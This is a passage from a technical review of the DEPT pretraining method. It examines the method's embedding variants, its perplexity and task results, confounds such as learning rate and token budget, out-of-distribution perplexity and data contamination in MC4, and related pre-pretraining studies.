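The next round starts from the new body. The main Pile models train for 27 rounds and the MC4 models for ten.

The three variants of DEPT treat the embeddings differently. GLOB has a single embedding table, which the workers copy, train and average just like the body. TRIM also has a single table, but each worker receives only the rows for tokens that occur in its source. Each token's new vector is then the average over only the workers that had it. In SPEC, each source gets its own randomly initialised table when it first takes part, and keeps it. The tables are never averaged, so they don't need to have the same tokens. In a version called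 SPEC-OPT, each source also has its own tokeniser, with 50,257 tokens fitted to its text.

Suppose an English worker and a Swahili worker take part in a round. The table below tracks three numbers through the round: one weight in the body, one entry in the vector for "Nairobi", which occurs in both sources, and one entry in the vector of a token that occurs only in Swahili. For simplicity, all the variants start from the same values, and training changes them in the same way.

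| | Start | After English training | After Swahili training | GLOB | TRIM | SPEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body weight | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| "Nairobi" | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.30 in English, 0.14 in Swahili |
| Swahili-only token | 0.20 | 0.12 (GLOB only) | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.40 in Swahili |

The body weight changed by +0.12 and −0.04, so the average change is +0.04. GLOB and TRIM give "Nairobi" a single compromise vector, while SPEC keeps two. The last row shows the push on absent tokens. GLOB averages the English worker's push on the Swahili token into the result, while TRIM avoids it because the English worker's vocabulary doesn't include the token.

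Averaging the weights of separately trained networks usually produces a useless model, but it works in DEPT because the copies start each round from identical weights and have only 500 steps to drift apart. Averaging also seems to stabilize training. When Iacob and colleagues trained standard models on the same mixtures at DEPT's learning rate, activations grew until training broke down, whereas under DEPT they stayed low.

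### Perplexity after a reset

SPEC has no embedding table that covers all the sources, so Iacob and colleagues gave every model new random embeddings and the same continued pretraining as the single-source models. SPEC-OPT also switched to the common vocabulary at this point, so its perplexity can be compared with the rest. For the models that have a common embedding table, the results table also shows results with kept embeddings.

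| Average perplexity | The Pile, reset | The Pile, kept | MC4, reset | MC4, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, sources weighted equally | 56.0 | 22.3 | 85.7 | 39.5 |
| Standard, in between | – | – | 76.2 | 34.6 |
| Standard, weighted by size | 36.9 | 22.8 | 54.9 | 35.3 |
| Active forgetting | – | – | 60.7 | – |
| Best single-source model | 33.9 | 28.9 | 50.1 | 46.7 |
| GLOB | 31.6 | 21.1 | 45.4 | 32.4 |
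| TRIM | 33.3 | 23.7 | 46.4 | 33.7 |
| SPEC | 32.7 | – | 46.9 | – |
| SPEC-OPT | 31.2 | – | – | – |

After a reset, the best DEPT variant was 15% better than the best standard model on The Pile and 17% better on MC4. On each individual source, at least one DEPT variant beat every standard model. DEPT also led when Iacob and colleagues weighted the sources of The Pile equally in continued pretraining (25.6 for GLOB against 31.1) and when they used a 12-block model (40.8 for TRIM against 57.0). Its average lead was similar on languages outside the training data.

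DEPT's lead over standard training is less impressive given the results for single-source models. After a reset, a body trained only on Wikipedia beat the best standard body, which had trained on Wikipedia and fifteen other sources. Four other single-source bodies on The Pile and four on MC4 also beat the best standard body. DEPT's lead over the best single-source body was 8% on The Pile and 9% on MC4. These smaller leads are a better estimate of how much the body gains from training on many sources. The rest of DEPT's lead over standard training needs another explanation, since it is hard to see why training on a broad mixture should produce a worse body than training on one part of it.

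### What caused the improvement

GLOB, which shares one embedding table, did slightly better than SPEC on both datasets. If separating the embeddings from the body were the main source of the gain, as the paper's title and motivation suggest, SPEC should consistently beat GLOB. The best variant also changed with the setting. SPEC-OPT was best on The Pile with sources weighted by size, GLOB with equal weights, and TRIM in the 12-block models.

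GLOB isn't a perfect control because, as Iacob and colleagues point out, its embedding tables also drift apart during each round. For 500 steps, the court-opinion worker adapts its copy to court opinions alone. The comparison therefore doesn't rule out some benefit from temporary separation, but it does show that sources can go a whole pretraining run without sharing an embedding table, with almost no harm to the body. That is the most interesting result in the paper, even if it doesn't explain why DEPT performs better.

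All three variants use local training followed by averaging. Iacob and colleagues also tested DEPT on C4, a collection of web pages, which they divided among the workers at random so that every worker had the same kind of text. DEPT then predicted its training text about as well as standard training did. So averaging apparently helps only when the sources differ, which fits the observation that standard training became unstable on mixed sources.

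Iacob and colleagues dealt with that instability by lowering the standard models' learning rates until they could finish training.

| Maximum learning rate | DEPT | Standard, equal weights | Standard, by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile, 24 blocks | 0.0003 | 0.00015 | 0.0002 |
| MC4, 12 blocks | 0.0006 | 0.0004 | 0.00045 |

DEPT's tolerance for high learning rates is a fair point in its favor, but it is less clear that this tolerance has to do with the body's abstractions. Iacob and colleagues stopped at the first rate that let a model finish training, and they say that with more resources they would also have tuned gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update. A stricter clipping threshold might have let the standard models train at the higher rate.

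The learning rate also matters after a reset, because continued pretraining starts from a model's maximum rate. The standard models therefore probably relearned their embeddings more slowly as well, and with only 1,200 or 2,400 steps available, this could hurt their results. In Nakatsuka and Kubo's much shorter test, the best rate for the new input table was 3 to 27 times their standard rate.

DEPT also trained on more tokens than the standard models. Four Pile workers take 500 steps each in every round, so over 27 rounds they process about 28 billion tokens. This agrees with Iacob and colleagues' remark that Pythia-410M, which trained on 300 billion tokens, used ten times as many. A standard model that takes 13,500 steps at the batch size they list for all their models processes about 7 billion. On MC4, by the same calculation, DEPT used about 8 billion tokens and the standard models under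 3 billion. Both kinds of model took the same number of sequential steps, which is the right comparison for someone whose machines would otherwise stand idle, but they didn't use equal data or compute.

More tokens can't be the whole explanation either. The average single-source body on The Pile had trained on under 2 billion tokens, and most of those bodies still beat the standard ones after the reset. The low learning rates are the more likely reason for the standard models' poor scores, while the extra tokens may account for part of DEPT's lead over the single-source bodies. A standard run with DEPT's token budget and a stabilised high learning rate would settle much of this. Running DEPT on The Pile with the sources shuffled among the workers would also help, because it would remove the specialisation but keep the averaging.

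### Keeping the common table

The lead mostly disappears when the models keep their embeddings. In that case, GLOB was 5% better than the best standard model on The Pile and 6% better on MC4, while TRIM was slightly better than the standard models on MC4 and worse on The Pile. With equal weights in continued pretraining, the order on The Pile reversed. TRIM scored 19.4, the best standard model 20.4 and GLOB 21.7 (lower is better). In the 12-block models, TRIM and the best standard model were about equal (31.1 and 31.2), and GLOB was worse at 32.4.

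The results behind the MC4 average also vary widely between languages. GLOB did better than every standard model on Chinese, Urdu, Malay and Swahili, but worse than the best of them on Italian, Serbian, Latin and English. On Italian, GLOB had a perplexity of 39.6, while the standard model trained on languages in proportion to their size had 25.2. Iacob and colleagues think these differences come mostly from how each method sampled its sources, which seems right.

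Iacob and colleagues infer from the reset results that DEPT's bodies are better and that its embeddings limit its performance. But the results for one of the standard models suggest that the reset test is a poor guide to the quality of a body. The Pile model trained with equal weights was by far the worst after a reset, at 56.0, yet with its embeddings kept it did slightly better than the other standard model. When only the mixture for continued pretraining was changed, from weights by size to equal weights, the equal-weights model's reset score improved to 31.1, while the other standard model's worsened from 36.9 to 44.5. A measure of the body alone shouldn't depend so much on the data the model trains on while it relearns its embeddings.

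If the push on absent tokens did lasting harm, TRIM, which removes those tokens from each worker, should produce much better embeddings than GLOB. When the embeddings were kept, TRIM did better than GLOB on the 12-block models and on The Pile with equal weights, but worse in the other two cases. Perhaps the harm is small because 500 steps are too few for serious damage, and because workers that have the token pull its vector back.

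### Scores on tasks

Iacob and colleagues fine-tuned the 24-block Pile models on four English tasks: RACE (exam questions about a text), MNLI (inference), STS-B (rating how similar two sentences are) and SST-2 (telling positive film reviews from negative ones). The scores are accuracies, except for STS-B, where they are correlations with human ratings. The column for standard models shows the better of the two models' scores on each task.

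| Task and embeddings | Best standard | Active forgetting | GLOB | TRIM | SPEC | SPEC-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE, reset | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| RACE, kept | 0.53 | – | 0.51 | 0.55 | – | – |
| MNLI, reset | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| MNLI, kept | 0.71 | – | 0.69 | 0.73 | – | – |
| STS-B, reset | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| STS-B, kept | 0.76 | – | 0.76 | 0.81 | – | – |
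| SST-2, reset | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| SST-2, kept | 0.83 | – | 0.82 | 0.86 | – | – |

After a reset, the DEPT models were ahead by a few points nearly everywhere, so their advantage extends beyond perplexity. With kept embeddings, GLOB lost its lead and TRIM had the best score on every task. Iacob and colleagues suggest that TRIM's changing vocabulary forces the body to adapt, as active forgetting does but more effectively. That is possible, but after a reset TRIM was no better than GLOB overall, and a more adaptable body should have done better there.

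After fine-tuning, GLOB did no better on any task with its old embeddings than with new ones, although keeping the old ones had lowered its average perplexity from 25.6 to 21.7.

### The comparison with Pythia

Pythia-410M, which did only somewhat better than the best single-source body after a reset, is also a useful comparison for DEPT. Its body is the same size as that of the 24-block models and had been trained on ten times as many tokens, but after a reset it scored 30.3, hardly better than SPEC-OPT's 31.2 (lower is better). With its original embeddings, it scored 10.9, about half of GLOB's 21.1.

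If Iacob and colleagues are right that the extra tokens mostly improved Pythia's embeddings, the body needs far less training than the embeddings to become useful, and one could stop training it early and keep training the embeddings.

The other explanation, that brief relearning limits every model, fits the DEPT results at least as well. The best single-source body, SPEC-OPT and Pythia were trained on anywhere from about 2 billion to 300 billion tokens, yet after a reset they all score between 30.3 and 33.9. With kept embeddings, the best models of the three kinds score 28.9, 21.1 and 10.9.

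Nakatsuka and Kubo's findings are another reason to think that the reset understates the quality of Pythia's body. The gap between 30.3 and 31.2 is only 0.03 in loss, while older OLMo 2 checkpoints lagged by 0.11 to 0.22 because of the conditions under which they received new embeddings. Iacob and colleagues also trained the body at a fairly high rate, a condition in which older checkpoints fell behind for reasons specific to them. But their relearning stage used about a thousand times as many tokens as Nakatsuka and Kubo's, giving the body much more time to catch up. OLMo 2 also differs from Pythia in design, and two models of other designs that Nakatsuka and Kubo tested showed no clear trend. Their work doesn't show that Pythia's body is much better than its score suggests, but it makes that score weak evidence that the body had stopped improving.

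The smaller Pythia-160M complicates both readings. With its original embeddings it averaged 33.1, slightly worse than 12-block DEPT models that had seen about a thirtieth as many tokens (31.1 for TRIM and 32.4 for GLOB). Iacob and colleagues think Pythia-160M is too small to benefit from so much data. The DEPT models had also just undergone continued pretraining on an equal mixture of the sources in the test, which Pythia had not.

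Relearning the embeddings for longer would distinguish between the two explanations. If Pythia's advantage is mainly in its original embeddings, it should stay close to the DEPT models however long they all relearn on the same text. If its body is better, it should outperform them once the new embeddings are good enough.

### What separate embeddings save and what they cost

Separate embeddings save memory even if they don't make a better body. Each SPEC worker for the 12-block multilingual model needs 125 million parameters instead of 278 million when it has its own tokeniser. In a model with a body of 1.2 billion parameters, the saving is 409 million parameters per worker. The eight small embedding tables add up to more than the one large table they replace, but no machine has to hold them all.

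Workers also exchange much less data. Standard training of the 278-million-parameter model exchanges all its parameters at every step, while GLOB exchanges an average of 0.56 million per step and SPEC 0.17 million. Most of this reduction comes from GLOB and SPEC communicating only once every 500 steps. SPEC also leaves out the embeddings, which reduces the exchange by another factor of about three. *Decoupled Embeddings for Pre-training (DEPT)*, a summary for practitioners by Iacob, Sani and Lane (2025), reports a total reduction of 714-fold for the billion-scale model. This makes training feasible over ordinary internet connections. Organisations with private text can also contribute to a common body without agreeing on a vocabulary.

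A separate embedding table can also fit its source more closely than a shared one. The single-source models with kept embeddings give an idea of the size of this benefit. The court-opinion model had a perplexity of 10.1 on court opinions, compared with 13.2 for GLOB, and the Swahili model had 17.8 on Swahili, compared with 24.6 for GLOB. Some of this advantage comes from the body, which had also specialised.

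SPEC's drawback is that it produces a good body but no embeddings for general use. For text that resembles one of the sources, developers can use that source's table. For anything broader, Iacob and colleagues train a new common table during continued pretraining. This requires text that is representative and not private, which is awkward for the organisations SPEC is meant for. The result also falls well short of a model that had a common table all along. On MC4, where lower is better, SPEC scored 46.9 after this stage, while GLOB, which kept its table and had the same further training, scored 32.4. Iacob and colleagues plan to try faster ways of producing the missing table, such as transferring vectors from another model. For now, developers who can use a common vocabulary have little reason to choose SPEC over GLOB or TRIM.

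Only DEPT's developers appear to have published tests of it. In their billion-scale run, one body trained with a separate vocabulary for each language, and English, which joined late, caught up with the other languages within one or two of its training turns. They did not train a standard model of that size for comparison.

A related design gave less encouraging results in *Nested Byte-Level Vocabularies Are Cheap to Deploy and Expensive to Share* (2026), which trained small decoders in which one body serves several vocabularies and the smaller vocabularies use a slice of the largest one's tables. The first two shared models ended more than 3% behind a model trained for the coarse vocabulary alone, which triggered a stopping rule fixed in advance and cancelled the larger runs. These models had very little spare capacity, with bodies of 3 to 11 million parameters and 200 million training tokens.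 Their vocabularies also had to share vectors, a constraint that SPEC removes.

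## What out-of-distribution perplexity shows

Iacob and colleagues also tested their models on text from outside the training data: web pages in Greek, Hindi and German, and chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system. They treat lower perplexity on this text as evidence that a body generalises better. This reasoning is appealing because a model can't have memorised a language it never saw. If it predicts that language better than another model does, it has presumably learned more about the structure that languages share.

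What out-of-distribution perplexity shows depends on how the model is trained on the target language or domain before testing, if at all. Zero-shot perplexity is measured without any such training. Researchers can also measure perplexity after learning new embeddings on target text, or track how fast it falls as the whole model trains on that text. A body that is an excellent starting point for Greek could still have very high zero-shot perplexity, because the Greek embeddings have not been trained to work with it.

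Most of the figures that Iacob and colleagues report for unseen data are zero-shot, even those for reset embeddings. After the reset, the models relearn their embeddings only from the eight training languages. A Greek token's vector, for example, starts at random and is not then trained on a Greek dataset.

### Scores on unseen languages and chat logs

Each cell gives perplexity with reset embeddings, followed by perplexity with kept embeddings where a model has them.

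| Model | Greek | Hindi | German | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, languages weighted equally | 5,661 → 1,699 | 4,600 → 1,366 | 1,339 → 386 | 3,867 → 1,150 |
| Standard, in between | 4,219 → 1,419 | 3,996 → 1,088 | 1,076 → 322 | 3,097 → 943 |
| Standard, weighted by size | 3,340 → 1,584 | 2,515 → 1,300 | 673 → 286 | 2,176 → 1,056 |
| Active forgetting | 2,450 | 2,413 | 716 | 1,860 |
| GLOB | 2,308 → 1,737 | 1,677 → 823 | 560 → 335 | 1,515 → 965 |
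| TRIM | 2,548 → 1,725 | 1,911 → 855 | 567 → 346 | 1,675 → 975 |
| SPEC | 2,232 | 1,579 | 545 | 1,452 |

When the embeddings are reset, all three DEPT variants have lower average perplexities than the other models, and SPEC's average is a third lower than the best standard model's. Keeping the embeddings improves every score and removes DEPT's lead, with the best standard model averaging 943 and GLOB 965. This order depends on the averaging method, because an average of perplexities gives most weight to the languages with the worst scores. Averaging the three losses and converting back to perplexity puts GLOB slightly ahead, at 783 against 792.

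The ranking also reversed on the chat logs. With reset embeddings, SPEC-OPT had a perplexity of 88.6 and the best standard model 99.0. With kept embeddings, the best standard model reached 54.1 and the best DEPT variant 56.8. Standard models with kept embeddings also had lower perplexity when continued pretraining weighted the sources equally (43.1 against 47.6) and among the 12-block models (68.4 against 81.1).

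The reset scores are a doubtful measure of the body on the chat logs, as they are on the training domains. For the standard model trained with equal weights, changing only the mixture used to relearn the embeddings moved the score from 163.6 to 72.9. Pythia-410M, which had trained on these logs, scored 7.8 with its own embeddings but 81.2 after a reset, not much better than SPEC-OPT.

Results from the single-source models suggest that perplexity on the chat logs depends in large part on vocabulary. After an embedding reset, the body trained on GitHub code had a perplexity of 120.7, among the worst, and the Stack Exchange body reached 100. With their old embeddings, both reached 70, better than any other single-source model. People in these channels discuss software, so the two models already had good vectors for many of the words.

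Still, scores on unseen data don't simply track scores on the training languages. After a reset, active forgetting had higher perplexity than the best standard model on the training languages (60.7 against 54.9) but lower perplexity on the unseen ones (1,860 against 2,176). Nearly all of that advantage came from Greek, where its perplexity was 27% lower. It was 4% lower on Hindi and 6% higher on German. Active forgetting also trained at DEPT's higher learning rate, so the resets may not be the only cause.

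Iacob and colleagues measured adaptation speed separately by training their models on Hindi, German and Swahili, starting from random embeddings. They report that DEPT bodies adapted fastest and reached the lowest perplexity. This test is more relevant to adding a language, but if each model adapted at its own learning rate, the difference in rates is a problem here too.

### What a perplexity of 2,232 means

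SPEC's perplexity on Greek is 2,232, which is a loss of 7.71 nats per token (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). Guessing evenly among all 250,112 tokens would give a loss of 12.43 nats. On a geometric average, SPEC therefore assigns the correct token 112 times the probability that even guessing would.

A model could achieve this by recognising only the Greek alphabet. The vocabulary comes from mT5, which covers 101 languages, so it has about 2,500 tokens per language on average. A model that recognises Greek text and spreads its probability evenly over 2,500 Greek tokens has a perplexity of 2,500. If it keeps half its probability for the languages it was trained on, its perplexity is 5,000. If it leaves only 1% for Greek, its perplexity is 250,000, about the same as guessing evenly over the whole vocabulary. The model is equally bad at predicting which Greek token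 comes next in all three cases, and the perplexity changes only with the share of probability it gives to Greek.

A more demanding baseline is unigram cross-entropy, the average loss of a model that ignores context and always predicts each token at its overall frequency. Iacob and colleagues report values of 7.5 for English, 7.7 for Italian, 9.7 for German, 13.9 for Hindi and 14.4 for Greek. These figures appear to be in nats and to use frequencies from the training mixture, since the Greek value is worse than guessing uniformly among all tokens, which could not happen with frequencies taken from Greek text. Greek frequencies would probably score near the English and Italian values, because the mixture covers those two languages well. If so, SPEC's 7.71 is about as good as predicting from Greek token frequencies alone.

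The same figures suggest that German was barely new to the models. Its unigram cross-entropy is lower than that of Chinese, Swahili, Urdu or Serbian, even though the models trained on all four. German shares many word fragments with English and Italian, and German phrases appear on web pages in other languages.

A better Greek score could still reflect a general skill learned from other languages, such as copying. If a Greek name occurs several times on a page, a body with good induction circuits can copy it from an earlier occurrence even when its tokens' vectors are nearly random, as long as they are distinct. But the average loss combines copying, recognising the alphabet and predicting punctuation, so it can't show how much each contributes.

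### Other languages in the training data

"Unseen" is also too strong a word for the test languages. The English training pages use 99% of the vocabulary, so many of the vocabulary's Greek and Hindi tokens must appear in them. Every multilingual model trained on those pages and relearned its embeddings on about 630 million tokens from the eight languages. If one in a thousand of those tokens was Greek, the embeddings were trained on 630,000 Greek tokens, enough to train the vectors of the most common ones to some extent.

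The single-source models give the clearest signs of stray text. The table again shows perplexity with reset and then kept embeddings.

| Trained on | Greek | Hindi | German | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 5,745 → 5,352 | 6,477 → 3,198 | 1,448 → 936 | 4,556 → 3,162 |
| Urdu | 2,597 → 3,189 | 2,371 → 775 | 691 → 802 | 1,886 → 1,589 |
| Malay | 2,673 → 2,984 | 2,329 → 2,492 | 599 → 620 | 1,867 → 2,032 |
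| Italian | 2,617 → 2,353 | 2,257 → 3,057 | 615 → 345 | 1,830 → 1,918 |
| Serbian | 2,992 → 2,175 | 2,648 → 3,399 | 657 → 644 | 2,099 → 2,072 |
| Latin | 2,839 → 717 | 2,825 → 2,480 | 747 → 241 | 2,137 → 1,146 |
| English | 3,344 → 1,315,878 | 3,361 → 679,659 | 835 → 11,446 | 2,513 → 668,994 |
| Swahili | 2,552 → 2,783 | 2,068 → 2,673 | 608 → 557 | 1,743 → 2,004 |

With kept embeddings, the English model's perplexity on Greek was five times that of blind guessing, so it must have given Greek tokens almost no probability. The same run's poor score on English suggested a failure in training. Because perplexity has no upper limit, one such result can dominate any average that includes it.

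With its old embeddings, the Latin model had a perplexity of 717 on Greek, about half that of the best model trained on all eight languages, and its German perplexity of 241 was also the lowest of any model. After its embeddings were reset, the same body was unremarkable on both languages, so training on Latin grammar is a poor explanation for the low scores. Embeddings for Greek tokens become useful only if those tokens occur in the training text, so the pages labelled as Latin probably contained Greek and German.

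An audit of MC4 makes this plausible but does not prove it. For *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) had volunteers label around a hundred sentences in each of 48 of its language collections. In the Latin collection, 82% of the labelled sentences were in Latin, 10% were in another language and 8% were not language at all. The audit does not list the other languages. The single-source models trained on roughly a billion tokens on average, so if other languages made up a similar share of the Latin model's tokens, it trained on around 100 million tokens of them.

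MC4's construction makes such mixtures likely. Each page gets a single language label, and the confidence required for that label was lowered to 70%, according to *IT5* (2022), which describes an Italian model trained on cleaned MC4 text. A Latin text with German notes can easily meet that threshold, and so might a German page template filled with "lorem ipsum", the imitation Latin that designers use as placeholder text.

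By contrast, McCarthy (2026), in *LAMB*, counted MC4's Latin among the clean sources when collecting 24 billion tokens of Latin to train a language model. The Latin parts of several other large web collections were full of other languages and lorem ipsum. However, McCarthy inspected samples only after discarding paragraphs in which fewer than 70% of the characters were Latin letters. This filter removes text written mainly in the Greek alphabet but not German, so the inspection is better evidence against German contamination than against Greek.

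The Urdu model raises the same suspicion. With kept embeddings it reached a perplexity of 775 on Hindi, better than GLOB's 823. The most likely explanation is that the Urdu pages contained Hindi passages, because the two languages use different scripts and Urdu text doesn't train most Hindi tokens. Hindi and Urdu have very similar grammar, but after a reset the Urdu body was no better on Hindi than the Malay or Swahili one. The similar grammar may still have helped the Urdu body make better use of the Hindi passages.

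Some of the Hindi test data may also be in other languages. In Kreutzer and colleagues' sample of MC4's Hindi pages, 20% of the sentences were not in Hindi. Suppose a fifth of the tokens in the Hindi test were English, and SPEC predicted them as well as it predicts other English text, with a loss of 4.22. Its overall loss on the test is 7.36, so its loss on the Hindi text alone would be (7.36 − 0.2 × 4.22)/0.8 = 8.15. That is a perplexity of about 3,500 instead of 1,579. One model could then score better than another on the Hindi test partly because it predicts English better.

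### Comparing models with different tokenisers

Per-token perplexity is also hard to compare between models that split text differently. A token may be a whole word in one vocabulary and a single letter in another, and short tokens are easier to predict because there are fewer plausible continuations.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the sentence | 40 | 20 |
| Perplexity | 20 | 200 |
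| Loss per token (nats) | 3.00 | 5.30 |
| Total loss (nats) | 119.8 | 106.0 |
| Bits per byte | 1.44 | 1.27 |
| Unigram cross-entropy | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Unigram-normalised loss | −2.0 | −2.7 |

Model A's perplexity is ten times lower, but model B assigns the sentence as a whole a higher probability. Bits per byte makes this visible by dividing the total loss by the length of the text, which is the same for both:

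bits per byte = (number of tokens × loss per token) / (number of bytes × log 2).

Unigram-normalised loss subtracts the unigram cross-entropy from the loss per token. It measures how much a model gains from using context, compared with predicting from the token frequencies of its own vocabulary alone. Iacob and colleagues mention it as a way to compare vocabularies of different sizes, citing work by Chaofan Tao and others.

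Neither measure makes different languages comparable. In UTF-8, an English letter takes one byte, a Greek letter two and a Devanagari letter three, so the loss on the same sentence is divided by more bytes in Greek than in English. Unigram normalisation is misleading if the frequencies come from other languages. Using the values that Iacob and colleagues report, SPEC's normalised loss is −6.7 on Greek and −3.3 on English, which would suggest that it predicts Greek far better. Most of the apparent gain on Greek comes from recognising the language, which a frequency table for the whole mixture cannot do.

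Iacob and colleagues' models all use the same tokeniser at test time within each language, so these problems don't affect how the models rank in that language. They do affect comparisons between Greek and German scores, and any average of the two.

### Predicting one loss from another

A model that predicts its training languages better usually predicts other languages better too. A score on unseen data therefore adds information only where it departs from this pattern. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, studied the pattern with 528 models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, trained on six datasets of web text, mathematics and code. For a model trained on one dataset and tested on another, they found that

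test loss ≈ K × (source loss − E)^κ + F,

where E is the lowest source loss that unlimited data and parameters could give, F is the corresponding floor for the test data, and K and κ are fitted constants. The curves also predicted the losses of models trained with twenty times as much compute.

In most cases κ was close to 1, so test loss fell roughly in proportion to source loss. The clearest exceptions were models trained on text with little code and tested on code. Their κ was well above 1, which means that further progress on English lowers the loss on code less and less. For example, if K = 1 and κ = 2, reducing the gap between source loss and its minimum from 1.0 to 0.5 lowers test loss by 0.75, but reducing it from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers test loss by only 0.19. The floor F also stayed well above the loss that a model trained on the target could reach, even when the source and target were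 fairly similar web collections. General structure learned from one source is evidently not enough to match training on the target.

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared over 6,000 checkpoints to find out what determines the shape of these curves. They used bits per byte where tokenisers differed. Changing the training data moved the curve substantially, and even removing duplicates from The Pile moved it slightly. Changing the tokeniser or replacing the transformer with Mamba, a very different design, made little difference. Model size, context length and optimiser settings had almost no effect.

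Two models with the same loss on general web text should therefore get nearly the same results on question-answering tasks if they trained on the same data, but can differ if they didn't. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured these results as the loss on the correct answer, which can fall steadily while the model remains unable to do the task. On one set of science questions, the Mamba model's loss followed the curve, but its accuracy never rose above chance.

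The same approach can test whether DEPT's scores on unseen languages show anything new. The next table compares reset models with the Swahili body, the best single-source one. Each figure is the average difference in loss, calculated from each language's perplexity. Negative numbers are better.

| Model | Eight training languages | Greek, Hindi and German |
|---|---|---|
| English only | +0.22 | +0.36 |
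| Standard, weighted by size | +0.09 | +0.19 |
| Active forgetting | +0.19 | +0.09 |
| GLOB | −0.10 | −0.13 |
| TRIM | −0.07 | −0.05 |
| SPEC | −0.07 | −0.17 |

Most of the scores on unseen languages can be predicted from the scores on the training languages. The eight single-source bodies rank in nearly the same order on both (a rank correlation of 0.93), and GLOB's lead on the unseen languages is about what its lead on the training languages would predict. Active forgetting and SPEC do clearly better on the unseen languages than this pattern suggests.

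These are also the two methods that don't keep a single embedding table throughout the body's training. That may make the body work better with embeddings it wasn't trained with, such as those it is given for Greek after a reset. This would help anyone adding a language, but it wouldn't mean that the body has learned more about language in general.

The pattern is only suggestive, because each method was run once. Greek and Hindi also have high losses, where Brandfonbrener and colleagues found their curves noisier and Mayilvahanan and colleagues saw departures from theirs. Iacob and colleagues' models tie their input and output embeddings, as did the only group of models that departed noticeably from the curves in Mayilvahanan and colleagues' tokeniser comparison. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect that the tying caused this departure but did not test it.

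### Controls for a convincing test

An out-of-distribution test first requires a target that is absent from the training data. For a natural language, researchers should count the target's tokens in every training stage, including the one that relearns the embeddings, and remove passages in its script. Languages in the Latin alphabet are harder to filter out because they share a script with English. A copy of English with new token numbers avoids the problem. Researchers should also remove English from the test text, because otherwise a model can improve its perplexity on "Hindi" by predicting the English passages better.

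The comparison then needs simple baselines. One is an untrained body with the same embedding training. Another is a table of target-language token frequencies, which would show whether the model uses context at all. Measuring loss separately on punctuation, repeated tokens and tokens appearing for the first time in the document would distinguish copying from other kinds of prediction. If SPEC's advantage on Greek were confined to repeated tokens, it would point to better copying. An advantage on first appearances, beyond what the frequency table gives, would be better evidence that the model has learned sentence structure.

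To attribute a difference to the method, researchers need to give each model the same data, the same number of tokens and its own best learning rate, and repeat the runs. They should compare models at equal loss on the training languages as well as at the end of training. Otherwise, a model may do better on Greek only because it does better on English and Swahili.

Finally, experiments should train the models' embeddings on target text, in amounts from perhaps a million tokens to a billion, and then measure both perplexity and performance on a task in the target language. A body that leads only at the smallest amounts is quicker to adapt, while one that still leads when more text no longer improves the embeddings is itself better suited to the target. Zero-shot perplexity cannot distinguish these cases, because the model's embeddings for the target have had almost no training.

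## Starting from a body trained on another language, code or synthetic data

The experiments with single-source models and DEPT had no untrained body for comparison. Studies of pre-pretraining, a short first stage of training on other data, normally include one. Many use the reset test, in which a donor trained on data such as German text or sequences of brackets gets new embeddings and a fresh learning-rate schedule before it trains on ordinary text. Some studies keep the donor's embeddings, so their results don't isolate the body's effect.

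Isabel Papadimitriou and Dan Jurafsky reported in 2020 that LSTMs, a kind of network that preceded transformers, reached lower perplexity on natural language if they were first trained on music, code or brackets.

A good result from such a run can be evidence that something carries over from the first stage, that the benefit lasts through long training, or that the first stage was worth its compute. These are quite different claims, and much of the disagreement in this field comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for the others.

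### Real languages, word classes and brackets

Fittschen and colleagues tested whether anything carries over and how long it lasts in models with 127 million parameters. They trained donor models on English, German or Turkish web text, on English with each word replaced by its part-of-speech tag, and on an artificial bracket language called *k*-Shuffle Dyck.

This language has *k* kinds of bracket. Every opening bracket needs a later closing bracket of the same kind, but pairs may cross, so ( [ { ] ) } is valid. If the brackets had to nest, ( [ { would have to close with } ] ). To generate the data, a program either opens a bracket of a random kind or closes an open one at each step, with equal probability, and never leaves more than 16 open. To predict the next token well, a model must track which kinds are open.

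The donors trained on between 1 million and 100 million words, then on English after the reset. The table shows the percentage by which the best donor of each type lowered perplexity compared with a random start, averaged over three seeds.

| First-stage data | 1M words of English | 3M | 10M | 30M | 100M | 300M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 36 | 35 | 45 | 21 | 3 | 1 |
| German | 40 | 37 | 35 | 14 | 2 | – |
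| Turkish | 43 | 31 | 37 | 13 | 0 | – |
| Part-of-speech tags | 19 | 12 | 20 | 13 | 2 | – |
| Shuffle Dyck | 21 | 13 | 11 | 8 | 4 | 3 |

A trained body helps when the target text is scarce. Most of the benefit doesn't come from knowledge of English, since German and Turkish donors did about as well as English ones with up to 3 million words of target text. German web pages contain some English, but training on the tag sequences, which contain no words, still gave a gain of 20% at 10 million words. Fittschen and colleagues attribute most of the English donor's head start to an induction circuit, which a randomly initialized model later learns by itself.

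After 300 million words, the English donor's gain is within the variation between seeds. One of the five bracket donors, the one trained on 100 million words, still leads the random start by 3%, and it beats the English donor trained on the same amount of data in every seed. The other four bracket donors finish within 1% of the random start.

Compared with using no donor, donors trained on only 1 million words of a real language raised perplexity by 24 to 51% after 10 or 30 million words of English, and by 6 to 13% after 100 million. Donors trained on the same amount of tags or brackets did little harm. Fittschen and colleagues do not explain this. The learning rate may be part of the reason, because they tuned it separately for each corpus and size. The best rate was 0.002 for 1 million words of English but 0.0003 for the same amount of tags, and training on a corpus this small takes fewer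 than a hundred steps.

The bodies trained on 100 million words of German or Turkish were among the best starting points with 10 million words of English training data, but with 100 million words of English they also ended up 4 to 5% worse than a random start.

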